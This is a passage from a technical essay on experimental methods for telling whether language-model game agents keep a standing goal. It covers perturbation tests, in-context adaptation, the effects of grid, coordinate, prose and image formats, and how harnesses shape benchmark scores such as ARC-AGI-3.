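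An experimenter could separate these explanations by announcing a real but irrelevant change, for instance that the green key now opens a second door with nothing behind it. An agent pursuing the box should leave that key alone, while an agent that treats the announcement as an instruction should fetch it. In the grids of Arghal and colleagues, the model sometimes fetched useless keys, which may be an example of this.

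Not telling the agent about the change removes this cue, but an agent that recovers from an unannounced change may still be pursuing only a goal given in its prompt. It also may not have worked out the new rule, since it could open the door by trying each key in turn.

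## If the agent adapts during the episode, what does that show about its goal?

An agent that opens a door by trying each key in turn has adapted to the change but may have learned very little. What its recovery shows about its goal depends on the information it had while recovering.

An Atari agent saw only four frames at a time, so if it still played well after a change, its policy must already have been flexible enough to handle the new version. A language-model agent may instead have recovered by using the record of its moves and rewards in its context. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that use such a record to improve their later choices without changing their weights. Training can strengthen this ability. *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025) reports that, after reinforcement learning, Llama 3.1 8B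 could use experience in its context to work out unfamiliar maps of the grid game Frozen Lake.

Adaptation during the episode, or *in-context adaptation*, is a rival explanation for an agent's recovery after the game changes. The agent may have kept its goal and revised its beliefs about the game, or it may have worked out a new goal from the rewards it received after the change.

### A coin that changes boxes

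In an invented game, the agent opens the left or right box each turn and then sees whether it earned a point. It can see which box holds a coin, and opening that box earns the point. The prompt explains the controls but doesn't say what to aim for. For 20 turns the coin is in the left box, and the agent opens that box every time. The experimenter then moves the coin to the right box while the agent watches.

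An agent that seeks coins sees that the coin is now in the right-hand box and opens that box at once. Another agent might infer its goal from the points it earns. All 20 of its points came from the left-hand box, so its goal has become opening that box. It opens the left-hand box twice more and earns nothing, then tries the right-hand box and earns a point, so its goal changes to opening the right-hand box.

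| Turn after the coin moves | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that seeks coins | right | right | right | right |
| Agent that infers its goal from points | left | left | right | right |

By the tenth turn the two agents behave identically. Their totals, 10 and 8 points, are close enough that the second agent could be mistaken for a coin seeker that occasionally makes mistakes. Suppose each agent departs from the move in the table 10% of the time. Opening the right box on the tenth turn then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so it is no evidence for or against coin seeking. Opening the right box on the first turn has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, which would raise the probability of coin seeking from 50% to 90%.

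The agent's first move after the coin is relocated shows what goal the agent had at that point, but not where the goal came from. The first 20 points fit "open the box with the coin" and "open the left box" equally well, so an agent could have inferred from them that the goal was to collect coins.

The agent also has to know about the change before it gets any feedback. If the agents couldn't see into the boxes, both would open the left one first, and both would then have a reason to try the other.

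An experimenter can reveal a change without letting the agent practise the choice being tested. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes such a task for people. Participants first saw two sequences of three stimuli, with a different reward at the end of each sequence. They then saw the sequences only from the second stimulus onward. In one condition the rewards had been swapped, and in the other the third stimuli had been swapped but still led to their old rewards. Participants then chose between the two opening stimuli, which they hadn't seen since the change. A person who connects the two phases should reverse their preference in both conditions, while a person who only remembers which opening stimulus used to lead to the larger reward should not. In a text game, the experimenter could show the agent that two corridors now lead to each other's rooms, then return it to the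 entrance.

### Changing what actions do or what earns rewards

Run and Ding distinguish changes in a game's dynamics (what each action does) from changes in its rewards. A change in dynamics makes the agent's old evidence about the effects of its actions misleading, while a change in rewards makes its most successful earlier runs bad examples to follow.

In the box game, the experimenter could change the dynamics by swapping the controls, so that the command "left" opens the right box. A coin seeker should then switch commands and keep collecting coins. To do this, it has to update its belief about the controls but not its goal.

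Changes in rewards are harder to interpret. Suppose the coin stays on the left but stops earning points, and a stone on the right starts to earn them. If the agent switches to the stone, it may have changed goals, or it may have wanted points all along and learned that they now come from stones. Both explanations predict the same choices as long as stones earn points. If the agent kept collecting worthless coins, that would show that points weren't its goal, unless it was acting from habit.

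A change in dynamics is therefore a better test of whether a goal persists. But whether a change counts as a change in dynamics or in reward can depend on how the experimenter describes the goal. When the coin moves from left to right, the reward for opening the left box changes, while the reward for finding the coin stays the same.

### Twenty unfamiliar games

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a language model can learn from its record of play when it can't rely on pretraining. It used 20 new text games whose hidden rules are unfamiliar or counterintuitive. In one game, working hard doesn't get the player promoted, but stealing a colleague's lunch helps. The agents know the goal and the available actions, and have to discover the rules by playing. The games measure in-context adaptation, but they are not perturbation tests because the rules stay the same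 throughout.

Eleven models played each game for five episodes, or ten in the five hardest games, and the team ran three separate trials. Scores are percentages of a reference score, which in most games is the best possible. The learning gain is the average score in the last two or three episodes minus the average in the first two or three.

For three models, the team also compared different ways of carrying experience from one episode to the next. An agent with no record forgot each episode before the next one began, while an agent with full histories had the complete text of earlier episodes in its prompt. OpenCode and Claude Code are general-purpose harnesses for coding agents. The table gives the average score, with the learning gain in brackets:

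| Model | No record | Full histories | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.6 (−5.1) | 48.2 (+11.4) | 53.8 (+21.3) | 62.3 (+27.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 31.9 (+0.3) | 48.0 (+16.9) | 50.2 (+17.1) | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 30.5 (−0.1) | 37.3 (+5.9) | 22.3 (+9.2) | – |

An agent with no record can't learn across episodes, so the 5.1-point drop for Opus 5 must come from chance or from differences in difficulty between episodes. With full histories, the gain was about 16.5 points higher for both Opus 5 and Kimi K3, so the improvement depended on what was in the prompt.

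Deleting the record removed what the agent had learned about the rules, but the prompt still stated the goal. The natural interpretation is that the agents revised their beliefs about how to reach a goal given in the prompt. Their improvement is not evidence of a standing goal.

In logs from a game called Poisoner, two models prompted with the same goal used the same kind of record very differently. The player serves dishes to a king and has to infer his tastes from what he accepts. His tastes stay the same between episodes while the menu changes. In one run, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three of the five episodes, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. In another run, Opus 5 compared accepted with rejected dishes, inferred a condition involving five features, and applied it to new menus.

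Changing the characters, objects or layout between episodes slowed some models' learning far more than others'. In OpenCode, Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per episode when the same version of a game repeated, but by only 2.23 when these features changed. For Opus 5, the figures were 4.10 and 3.51.

Agents also learned rules and then failed to plan with them. In Haunted Inn, the player must assign guests to rooms without breaking taboos. Opus 5 noted that actors and scholars must not be neighbours and that guests with lanterns must avoid rooms with mirrors. It then gave each guest the first room that seemed suitable, which left no safe room for the last actor. In the next episode it kept some rooms in reserve. An experimenter who saw only the first result might conclude that the agent didn't know the rules or didn't care about the guests, when it had failed to look ahead.

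A mistaken belief can have a similar effect. In GemForge, where players combine ingredients into gems, Opus 5 concluded after one failed combination that it should never combine third-tier gems. It then repeated a plan worth 426 points, when the best possible score was 791.

Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game. The best player's peak score in each game averaged 84.3, slightly above the 81.8 of Opus 5 in Claude Code. This comparison favors the humans because it picks the best of more than 20 people for every game. The average across all participants was 43.6, below the score of every agent except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode.

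The choice of harness made a large difference to learning. OpenCode lets the model look back over past results, do calculations or test a plan before it acts, and Opus 5 gained nearly twice as much with it as with plain histories. GPT-5.6-SOL gained 14.5 points in OpenCode and 22.2 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. But GPT-5 Mini averaged 15 points less in OpenCode than with plain histories. The speed of recovery after a change therefore depends on the harness as well as the model's weights.

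### Copying earlier attempts

An agent that improves as its record of past responses and rewards grows may not be learning from the rewards. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) gave language models their earlier responses with a numerical reward for each, and found that responses improved as this record grew. The paper concludes that the models can optimise rewards within their context.

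Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested that conclusion by altering the rewards. Their main model, Qwen 3.5 9B, repeatedly attempted programming tasks and simulated science experiments, with up to ten earlier attempts in its prompt. It did better with those attempts in the prompt than without them. It improved almost as much when the rewards were random, missing, or reversed so that the worst attempts appeared to be the best.

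In a further experiment, six models saw a fixed set of attempts at programming tasks, labelled with true, random or reversed rewards. Models did better with the true rewards than with either alternative in only 14 of 360 combinations of task and model. In 213 of the 360, seeing the attempts didn't help at all. These results probably understate the effect of rewards, because the researchers counted ties as showing no effect.

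Qwen often copied programs from its record of earlier attempts. When the prompt contained no record, 16.3% of its programs matched one in the comparison set by coincidence. The share was 34.3% when the prompt included that set without rewards, and 30.5% when it also included the true rewards. Labelling every attempt a complete failure lowered the share only to about 27%, and explicitly telling the model to try something different hardly changed it. The team tested only small and mid-range models, and larger ones may respond more to rewards.

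Copying can explain why an agent keeps making an outdated move. Many harnesses add each failed action to the record word for word, and *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why small models repeat an action right after being shown that it failed. Copying explains recovery less well, because an agent whose record contains only "left" has no example of "right" to copy. Something else has to prompt the first switch.

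An agent could adapt during an episode by following a simple rule of repeating what worked and changing after a failure. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents several interchangeable groups of tools and silently changed which group worked. Ye also told some agents to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. The test's score reaches 1 only if every call after every change goes to the working group. The instruction raised it from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but made little difference to two weaker models. The rule contains no goal beyond avoiding failure, so a quick recovery alone doesn't show that an agent is pursuing anything more specific.

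### Scoring the first move

Scoring only the first move after a visible change rules out learning from later rewards, but the agent can still reason before that move. Okcu and colleagues interrupted GPT-OSS-20B while it was reasoning about its next move in a grid and made it choose immediately. In the first tenth of its reasoning, it gave an average probability of 0.35 to the move it would eventually make. By the final quarter, this had risen to 0.92. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling. A reasoning model could therefore start by favoring the habitual move and correct itself before it acts.

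The drawback is that each episode provides only one observation, which may be a slip or a misreading of the screen. With a language model, the experimenter can copy the conversation just before the change and sample the next move many times. One copy can continue without a change as a control. Ye used such branches after a shared history of 40 turns. Over the next 25 turns, DeepSeek V4 Pro directed 86% of its calls to the working group if nothing had changed, 53% if an earlier group had started working again, and 40% if a group had started working for the first time. However, repeated samples of the first move from one history show only how the agent responds to that history, so the experimenter still needs many different histories.

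If the agent receives no rewards during the test, its later moves can also be evidence about its goal. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* compared people's last ten choices in training with their first ten in an unrewarded test. In the test, people chose the option linked to the devalued outcome less often, and they couldn't have learned to do so from rewards during the test.

### Withholding rewards

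If the harness withholds rewards after the change, the agent can't use them to infer a new goal. In the box game, the harness would keep showing the coin but stop reporting points. It would also have to hide other signs of success, such as the coin disappearing when the agent opens the box.

If a test gives no feedback, the agent has to understand the game beforehand, because it can't correct a misunderstanding during the test. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* describes a task in which people learned which movement of a snack machine produced which outcome, and had to answer six questions in a row correctly before the test. They were then told that one outcome was worth fewer credits, and chose between the movements without feedback. An experimenter could ask a language model similar questions about its game as a capability control.

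A long test without rewards creates a new problem, because the agent may take the missing points as evidence that coins no longer earn anything. A sensible agent might then try something else. Experiments by Kwon and colleagues also suggest that the agent can keep copying its earlier moves without rewards, so this control doesn't eliminate the influence of the record.

### Clearing the memory

To remove that influence, the experimenter can delete the earlier moves and rewards, then let the agent continue from the same position with the same instructions. The experimenter must also delete any notes or summaries the harness has saved, because these can contain conclusions drawn from the earlier moves and rewards. If the agent still opens the box with the coin, its choice doesn't depend on a goal inferred from the deleted record. The goal could still come from the instructions or the weights,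 or the agent could be doing what games with coins usually require.

The main drawback of clearing the record is that the agent also loses what it has learned about the game. Opus 5's average score in Learn2Play Bench was 11.6 points lower without a record than with full histories, although its prompted goal was the same. A failure after clearing may therefore reflect ignorance of the rules. The experimenter can replace the record with a neutral description of the current rules, as long as it doesn't mention what earns points.

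Experimenters can also delete only part of the record. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had agents choose actions under hidden rules that changed without notice. By default, they removed completed cases and the agent's choices from the context but kept the rewards and the results of any experiments the agent had run. Leaving the completed cases in the context raised the average score by 9.4 points, on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100. An agent that can't see its earlier moves can't copy them, but it also has less evidence about the rules.

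Clearing the whole record at the moment of change makes the test easier in one respect, because the agent no longer has to ignore outdated evidence. Run and Ding recommend measuring this separately by giving the agent the same situation with two different records:

sensitivity to outdated evidence = score with current evidence only − score with current and outdated evidence

In an invented example, an agent opens the coin's box 95% of the time when its prompt contains only current evidence, but 60% of the time when the prompt also contains its 20 earlier successes with the left box. The agent can evidently read the screen and choose the coin, but its history pulls it towards the left box, so it opens the coin's box less often, by 35 percentage points.

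### Starting a fresh conversation

A fresh conversation goes further than clearing the memory, because the experimenter can also reword the prompt and start from another position. Nothing the agent wrote or inferred earlier should carry over. Some harnesses store information between sessions, so Li and colleagues turned off Claude Code's automatic memory and ran Codex in a mode that doesn't save the session.

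If the agent seeks coins in many fresh conversations, a goal it picked up in one of them can't explain this. But the behavior is evidence for a standing goal only if the instructions vary or don't state the goal.

In a fresh conversation, the agent also never experiences a change. It finds the coin in the right-hand box and has no reason to expect it anywhere else, so opening that box can't show that it gave up an old belief while keeping its goal. Testing that requires a conversation in which the agent has learned to expect the coin on the left, but that history also gives it opportunities to copy or to infer the goal.

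## How much depends on how the game is shown?

An agent that seeks the coin will still open the wrong box if it misreads where the coin is. How well a language model reads a game depends partly on whether the harness presents it as a grid of characters, a list of coordinates, prose, structured data or an image. Switching formats doesn't change the game or the goal, so if the agent then plays much better or worse, the difference probably comes from how well it reads the game or reasons about what it has read. Problems with reading or reasoning can also make an agent fail after a perturbation.

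### One room in three formats

Suppose an agent (A) has to reach a coin (C) in a room with four rows and four columns, where # is a wall. The harness could show the room as a character grid:

```
. . . C
. # # #
. . . .
A . . .
```

It could list coordinates instead, giving the row from the top and then the column from the left:

```
agent: (4, 1)
coin:  (1, 4)
walls: (2, 2), (2, 3), (2, 4)
```

Or it could describe the room in prose:

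> You are in the bottom-left corner of a four-by-four room. The coin is in the top-right corner. A wall crosses the second row from the top, with a gap only at the left end.

With coordinates, the agent can subtract to find that the coin is three rows up and three columns to the right. Recognizing that the right-hand side of the room is a dead end is harder, because the agent has to work that out from three pairs of numbers. The prose description mentions the gap, so whoever wrote it has already done part of the planning. The grid shows everything without emphasizing any part of it, but the agent has to reconstruct the rows and columns.

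This is harder than it looks because a language model receives text as a one-dimensional sequence of tokens. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) explains that the model must infer any two-dimensional structure from cues such as line breaks. If every cell and line break in the grid above takes one token, the coin is token 4 and the wall directly below it is token 9. Vertical neighbours are therefore five tokens apart, while horizontal neighbours are one token apart. In a grid 15 cells wide, like the largest mazes Arghal and colleagues used, vertical neighbours would be 16 tokens apart.

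In *Stuck in the Matrix*, Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find words in grids of letters. The models did best when the word ran left to right and worst when it ran bottom to top. In another task, the models had to say which quarter of a grid contained an X. Most errors began with misreading the X's position. The models usually named the correct quarter for the position they had settled on, even when that position was wrong. An agent that misreads positions in this way might appear to be pursuing the wrong target in a game.

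The models also found the correct quarter of the grid more often when there were no spaces between characters. With spaces, OpenAI's tokenizer turned each dot and the following space into one token, but without them it could merge up to 32 dots into one. This perhaps helped because there were fewer tokens to count and the X stood out. However, *CharBench* (2025) found that models are worse at locating a character within a word when it belongs to a longer token. Merging may therefore help models find a lone X but make it harder for them to locate a gap in a row of # signs.

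### No text format is always best

In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) gave Llama 3 models the same navigation task in six text formats and ran each model 100 times in each format. The 8-billion-parameter model reached the goal in 66% of runs when it received coordinates as JSON, but in only 30% when it received a grid of symbols, its best format without coordinates. The goal was the same throughout, so an experimenter who used only the grid could easily have underestimated how consistently the model pursued it. Format mattered less for the largest models, with 70 and 90 billion parameters, which both succeeded in more than 74% of runs in every format. The 90-billion-parameter model succeeded in 98% of runs with JSON.

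The rooms in this experiment were only five squares wide and contained an agent and a goal, so subtracting coordinates was enough to find a correct move. Coordinates might have had less of an advantage in a maze.

*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) reports that small Qwen models scored higher when a game was shown as a character grid than when it was described in prose. The benchmark has 37 grid-world tasks and can present each position as a character grid, prose, structured data, an image or raw arrays of numbers, but the experiments compare only the grid with prose, and only for the small Qwen models. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a strong reference program scores 1, Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning scored 0.228 with the grid and 0.181 with prose. The other Qwen models also scored higher with the grid. The models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received only the grid, and no vision-language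 model was tested, so the results don't show how images or structured data would affect a language-model agent.

Even the grid and the prose differ in content as well as format. In Agentick's own example, the prose describes a gold door as "to your right (3 steps)", when it is two squares to the right and one down. The prose also leaves out the walls inside the room. An agent that reads prose well could still lose its way because it lacks this information. Berseth acknowledges that the formats don't convey equivalent information, and gives the example of images in which perspective hides some squares.

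Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, also preferred a character grid, which seemed the most reliable of the four text formats they tried with Llama 3 70B, though they give no figures for the comparison. Even in this format, they judged that the model had interpreted the grid correctly in only 76% of the 30 suggested moves they read. When it had, its reasoning about the move was sound 84% of the time.

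### The same puzzle as text and as an image

Switching between text and images can make a larger difference. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) redrew four of its visual puzzles in text characters. GPT-5's success rate was often three to four times as high with the text version. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with text on one puzzle, worse on another and about the same on the other two. The two open-weight models did poorly in both formats.

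The pattern reversed for every model on one puzzle, Matchstick Equation. Wang and colleagues suggest that irregular shapes and spacing distorted the large digits, which were drawn with text characters. Text arranged this way is still a drawing, and it may be harder to read than an ordinary image.

VisGym also shows how poor perception could be mistaken for a lost goal. The team gave models an image of the finished puzzle at the start, which usually helped. On two puzzles, though, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with this image and often stopped early, with the pieces visibly out of place. The researchers showed Gemini 100 pairs of starting and finished images from each puzzle and asked whether the two images looked exactly the same. It wrongly answered yes for 80% of the pairs from one puzzle and 57% from the other. Gemini probably stopped because it judged the puzzle complete, but someone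 who saw only its moves might have concluded that it had given up.

A model can also read an image correctly and still reason badly from it. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) presented identical problems as text and as images of that text, and every model did worse with the images. A control using text extracted from the images indicated that the models could read the problems, so the difficulty seemed to be reasoning directly from an image. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B solved about 10% of grid puzzles from text alone, but only 2.8% when it received the puzzle images as well as the text.

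How an image depicts the squares also affects how well models read it. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) found that models read a grid of text symbols in an image much better than a grid of filled squares. With a 0 or 1 printed inside each square, Claude and Gemini read the sparsest of three test grids perfectly, but ChatGPT did not improve.

### Grid games rebuilt as short strings

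Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026), in *DiG-bench*, tried to remove the need for visual and spatial perception. They took five games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of grid games without instructions, and rebuilt their logic as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, taking 29 steps per level on average, compared with 47 for people. The medians were almost the same, at 24 for Gemini and 23 for people, so most of the difference in averages probably comes from a few levels that took people very long.

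This suggests that perception causes some of the difficulty of the original games. But the rebuilt games aren't exact equivalents, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial. Battleday and colleagues call the result only a "crude view" of how hard the puzzles would be without perception and spatial reasoning. Removing a spatial puzzle may also remove planning that it required. The study compared Gemini with people on the rebuilt games, not with its own performance on the originals, so it can't measure the effect of format. The team also pooled Gemini's runs from two harnesses.

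The main benchmark has 70 other games, also written as short strings. The player has to discover the rules and how to win. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the games without the rules and 69 when given a short description of the rules, including how to win. When the games were easy to perceive, most of its remaining failures came from not knowing the rules or the objective.

### Older models' errors with symbols and distance

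Models misread the character grids in *GVGAI-LLM*, a benchmark of 118 arcade-style games (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They confused rows with columns, reversed up and down, or treated distant objects as adjacent because they appeared on the same line.

Some models also lost track of their own character. When the player picks up a key, the game changes the character's label from "nokey" to "withkey". A Gemini Pro model often responded as if the character had disappeared and a new object had appeared, although the prompt explained both the rule and the new symbol. OpenAI's o3-mini handled the change correctly. A rule perturbation that changes a label could cause this error in an agent that understands the new rule and still has its goal.

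Agents also walked repeatedly into walls that separated them from a key. Lost games averaged 137 consecutive steps of this kind, compared with 14 in won games. Lost games may simply have lasted longer. By default, the harness also didn't show the agent its earlier moves, so an agent that saw the same position again could easily repeat its mistake. Moving towards a key and hitting a wall is little evidence that the agent was indifferent to the key. When Li and colleagues added explicit coordinates to the prompt, GPT-4o-mini won at most two more of its 25 runs in any game, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement.

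Recent models no longer make many of these errors. GPT-4o-mini won 4% of its runs in a navigation game called Escape and none in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Gemini 3 Flash, which the team added later, won 96% and 68%. It did better in both than a search program that had won an international competition for this type of game. However, none of the language models won a run of Boulderdash, which combines large maps with falling boulders and fast enemies, while the search program won 56%. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) also reports that most models struggled with grids given as text, but that recent ones were overcoming the difficulty.

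### Comparing the effects of format and perturbation

A perturbation usually changes what the agent reads. Moving a coin reorders the tokens in a grid and may put the coin where the model tends to misread it. An experimenter can check for this by running the original and altered games in several formats. The *perturbation effect* is the change in score within one format. The *format effect* is the difference between the highest and lowest scores across formats in the original game.

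A cautious rule is to count a perturbation effect as evidence about the agent's goal only if it appears in every format and is larger than the format effect. The following numbers are invented. They show how often three agents reach a coin before and after it moves:

| Agent | Grid | Coordinates | Prose | Format effect | Perturbation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% → 45% | 94% → 50% | 86% → 42% | 8 points | 44 to 45 points |
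| B | 90% → 45% | 94% → 92% | 86% → 85% | 8 points | 1 to 45 points |
| C | 90% → 82% | 70% → 61% | 60% → 52% | 30 points | 8 to 9 points |

Agent A passes because its score falls by about half in every format. Trouble with a single format therefore can't explain the drop. The agent may have been going to the coin's old position, but the experimenter still needs a capability control to check that it could reach the new one.

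Agent B gets the same result as agent A in the grid, but it reaches the moved coin almost every time in the other formats. It evidently still pursues the coin when it can read the coin's location. An experimenter who tested only the grid would have drawn the same conclusion about both agents.

Agent C's score falls slightly in every format. With enough runs, the experimenter could show that this drop isn't due to chance. But changing only the format of the original game can shift this agent's score by 30 points, so a drop of 8 or 9 might only mean that the moved coin is slightly harder to read. The rule can therefore reject real effects, since a small change in what the agent pursues would be hard to detect if the agent reads some formats badly.

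The rule works only if the formats contain the same information, which was not true of the prose in Agentick. The agent also has to play reasonably well in each format before the change. If it reaches the coin in only 3% of runs with images, its score can hardly fall when the coin moves, so the lack of a drop is not evidence about its goal.

It also helps to test separately whether the model reads the screen correctly. *Where It Breaks* (2026) did this for a Pac-Man agent that worked from screenshots. After visual training on maps of one size, the model transcribed the whole map without error in 48.2% of 531 screenshots. Training on several sizes, followed by training of its language component, raised this to 80.4%. In a perturbation test, the experimenter could compare transcription accuracy before and after the change.

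The reading test should ask for information that the agent needs. Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents*, asked small Qwen3 models for the coordinates of their own character. The models often got them wrong but sometimes still played well, perhaps because they relied on where things were relative to the character. It would be fairer to ask an agent like this which neighbouring squares are walls, or whether the coin is to its left or right.

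## How much depends on the prompts, memory and tools around the model?

Besides controlling the format of a game, a harness can repeat the goal, store notes or run programs that plan for the model. Opus 5 learned much faster in Learn2Play Bench when it played in a coding harness, and a sentence of encouragement led Gemini 2.0 Flash to build taller towers. A harness can also make an agent seem more or less committed to a goal than another harness would.

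### How a harness can create or hide persistence

Suppose an experimenter asks an agent to fetch a coin from the left side of a maze, then moves the coin to the right side.

| The harness supplies | How it can create persistence | How it can hide persistence |
|---|---|---|
| The goal, repeated every turn | The agent reads "fetch the coin" before every move, so it can't lose track of it | The repeated text still says that the coin is on the left |
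| A list of legal moves | In a narrow corridor, most listed moves lead towards the coin | The list leaves out a newly opened door |
| Notes | A note about the coin survives after the original instruction has dropped out of the context | An old note sends the agent to the left |
| A search program | Once the model names the coin as its target, the program plans every step | The program searches a map of the old maze |
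| A simulator | The agent makes its wrong turns in the simulator, and only the good route appears in the game | The simulator still has the old layout and rejects the good route |
| A retry after an illegal move | Retries turn a series of blunders into steady progress | The agent repeats the rejected move until its turns run out |

The search program also affects how much evidence a run contains. If the program plans 30 moves to the coin, the model has made only one decision, so counting each move as an observation would greatly overstate the evidence. A list of legal moves from the harness can also spoil a test of an unannounced change. If the list includes "open the door with the green key", it reveals the new rule to the model.

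### Games without stated rules or objectives

Researchers now compare harnesses mainly on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of grid games that Battleday and colleagues partly rebuilt as text. The player sees grids of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has up to seven actions, such as direction keys and clicks, but isn't told what the objects are, what the actions do or what completes a level. In one public game, clicking a tile changes its colour, and patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Later levels keep the basic mechanics but add new objects, layouts or constraints, so each one resembles an unannounced perturbation.

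The score compares the agent's number of actions with that of people playing for the first time. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public, as it explains in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The baseline for each level, b, is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, give the full formula. An agent that completes a level in a actions gets

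level score = min(100 × (b ÷ a)², 115)

and an agent that doesn't complete it within 5b actions gets 0. The game score is an average in which the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. It can't exceed the percentage of this total weight that belongs to completed levels.

Suppose a game has three levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions. An agent completes the first in 16 actions, which earns the maximum of 115, and the second in 40, which earns 25. It never completes the third. Its score is (1 × 115 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 0) ÷ 6 = 27.5, below the cap of 50.

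Because the formula squares the ratio, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the median person gets only a quarter of the credit. A low score may therefore reflect cautious exploration or a failure to work out the rules or the objective, none of which implies that the agent wasn't trying to complete the level.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC Prize tests models in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model has to write notes to retain information. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's provider. For GPT-6 Astra, these preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. By default, neither harness lets the model run code, according to ARC Prize's testing policy.

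The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Across reasoning settings, its scores varied by 45 percentage points in the Standard harness but only three in the Provider Adapter. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance, but chance can't explain a gap of at least 36 points between the two setups at every level of effort.

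The weights and the games were the same in both columns. Astra evidently could find and pursue the objective when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning, but an observer who saw only the Standard runs might have concluded that it often gave up on the objective or never formed one.

Comparisons between models are misleading if they mix harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%. The latest entries in ARC Prize's *Results*, from November 2026, are 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The list doesn't label the harness, but these are probably not Standard scores, because its 99.95% for GPT-6 fits Astra's Provider Adapter run.

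In July 2026, OpenAI objected to the benchmark's official set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The two settings retained GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensed its context. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's argument that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical set-up. ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings makes the comparison fair. Both positions are reasonable, because a harness that treats every model identically may still suit some better than others.

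### Which parts of the harness matter

Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, added parts to a harness one at a time while GPT-5.6 Sol played the 25 public games:

| Harness, with each row adding to the one above | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness with text grids | 13.33 |
| Images in place of text grids | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation | 65.82 |
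| Two files of notes, with advice on using them | 70.05 |
| A store of every past image, which the model can search | 94.10 |
| Exact colours of chosen pixels | 99.00 |

How much each part of a harness contributes depends on the other parts. Using images raised the official harness's score by 34 points, but when Han and colleagues put text grids back into the complete harness, the score hardly changed. The format effect from the previous section can therefore be large in one harness and negligible in another.

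In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which the model writes a program that predicts the effect of each action. The harness checks the program against everything that has happened so far and can use it to search for a plan. It carries out the plan one action at a time and cancels the remaining actions as soon as a prediction fails.

That last feature can make the agent look much more responsive to change. In one level, the agent had to reach a goal before running out of energy, and each refuelling station worked only once. Without the check on predictions, the agent assumed the stations were reusable. It continued for 42 actions after its first failed prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. In a perturbation test, these 42 actions would look like a habit, although the agent was carrying out a plan to reach the goal. In the ten hardest games,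 removing the check lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 72.9% to 52.4%, a larger drop than when the search for plans was removed.

### Perfect scores and harnesses that models build

VISTA scored 100 on the public games with Opus 5. Tycho, an earlier harness by Lehmann, Vahdati and a colleague, also scored 100, with both Opus 5 and Sol. Another harness, Retrodict, scored 99.86 with Sol.

The human baseline comes from people who were seeing the games for the first time, but some of these harnesses came from developers who already knew the games. Tycho's developers tried four designs on all 25 public games with an older model and picked one before running the newer models. Retrodict's developer had also made earlier attempts at all the public games. Even if the model starts each game with an empty memory, its harness may contain what people learned from those games. For instance, a developer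 who has noticed that many levels end when pieces cover their targets could tell the agent to look for targets, and the agent would then work out less of the objective by itself. The models may also have encountered the public games in training.

Lehmann and Vahdati took the human developers out of this process. They had seven models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, build their own harnesses. Three attempts for each of these nine combinations produced 27 harnesses. Each model received the results from five games and revised its harness twice, and the experimenters tested every version on 20 games not used in the revisions.

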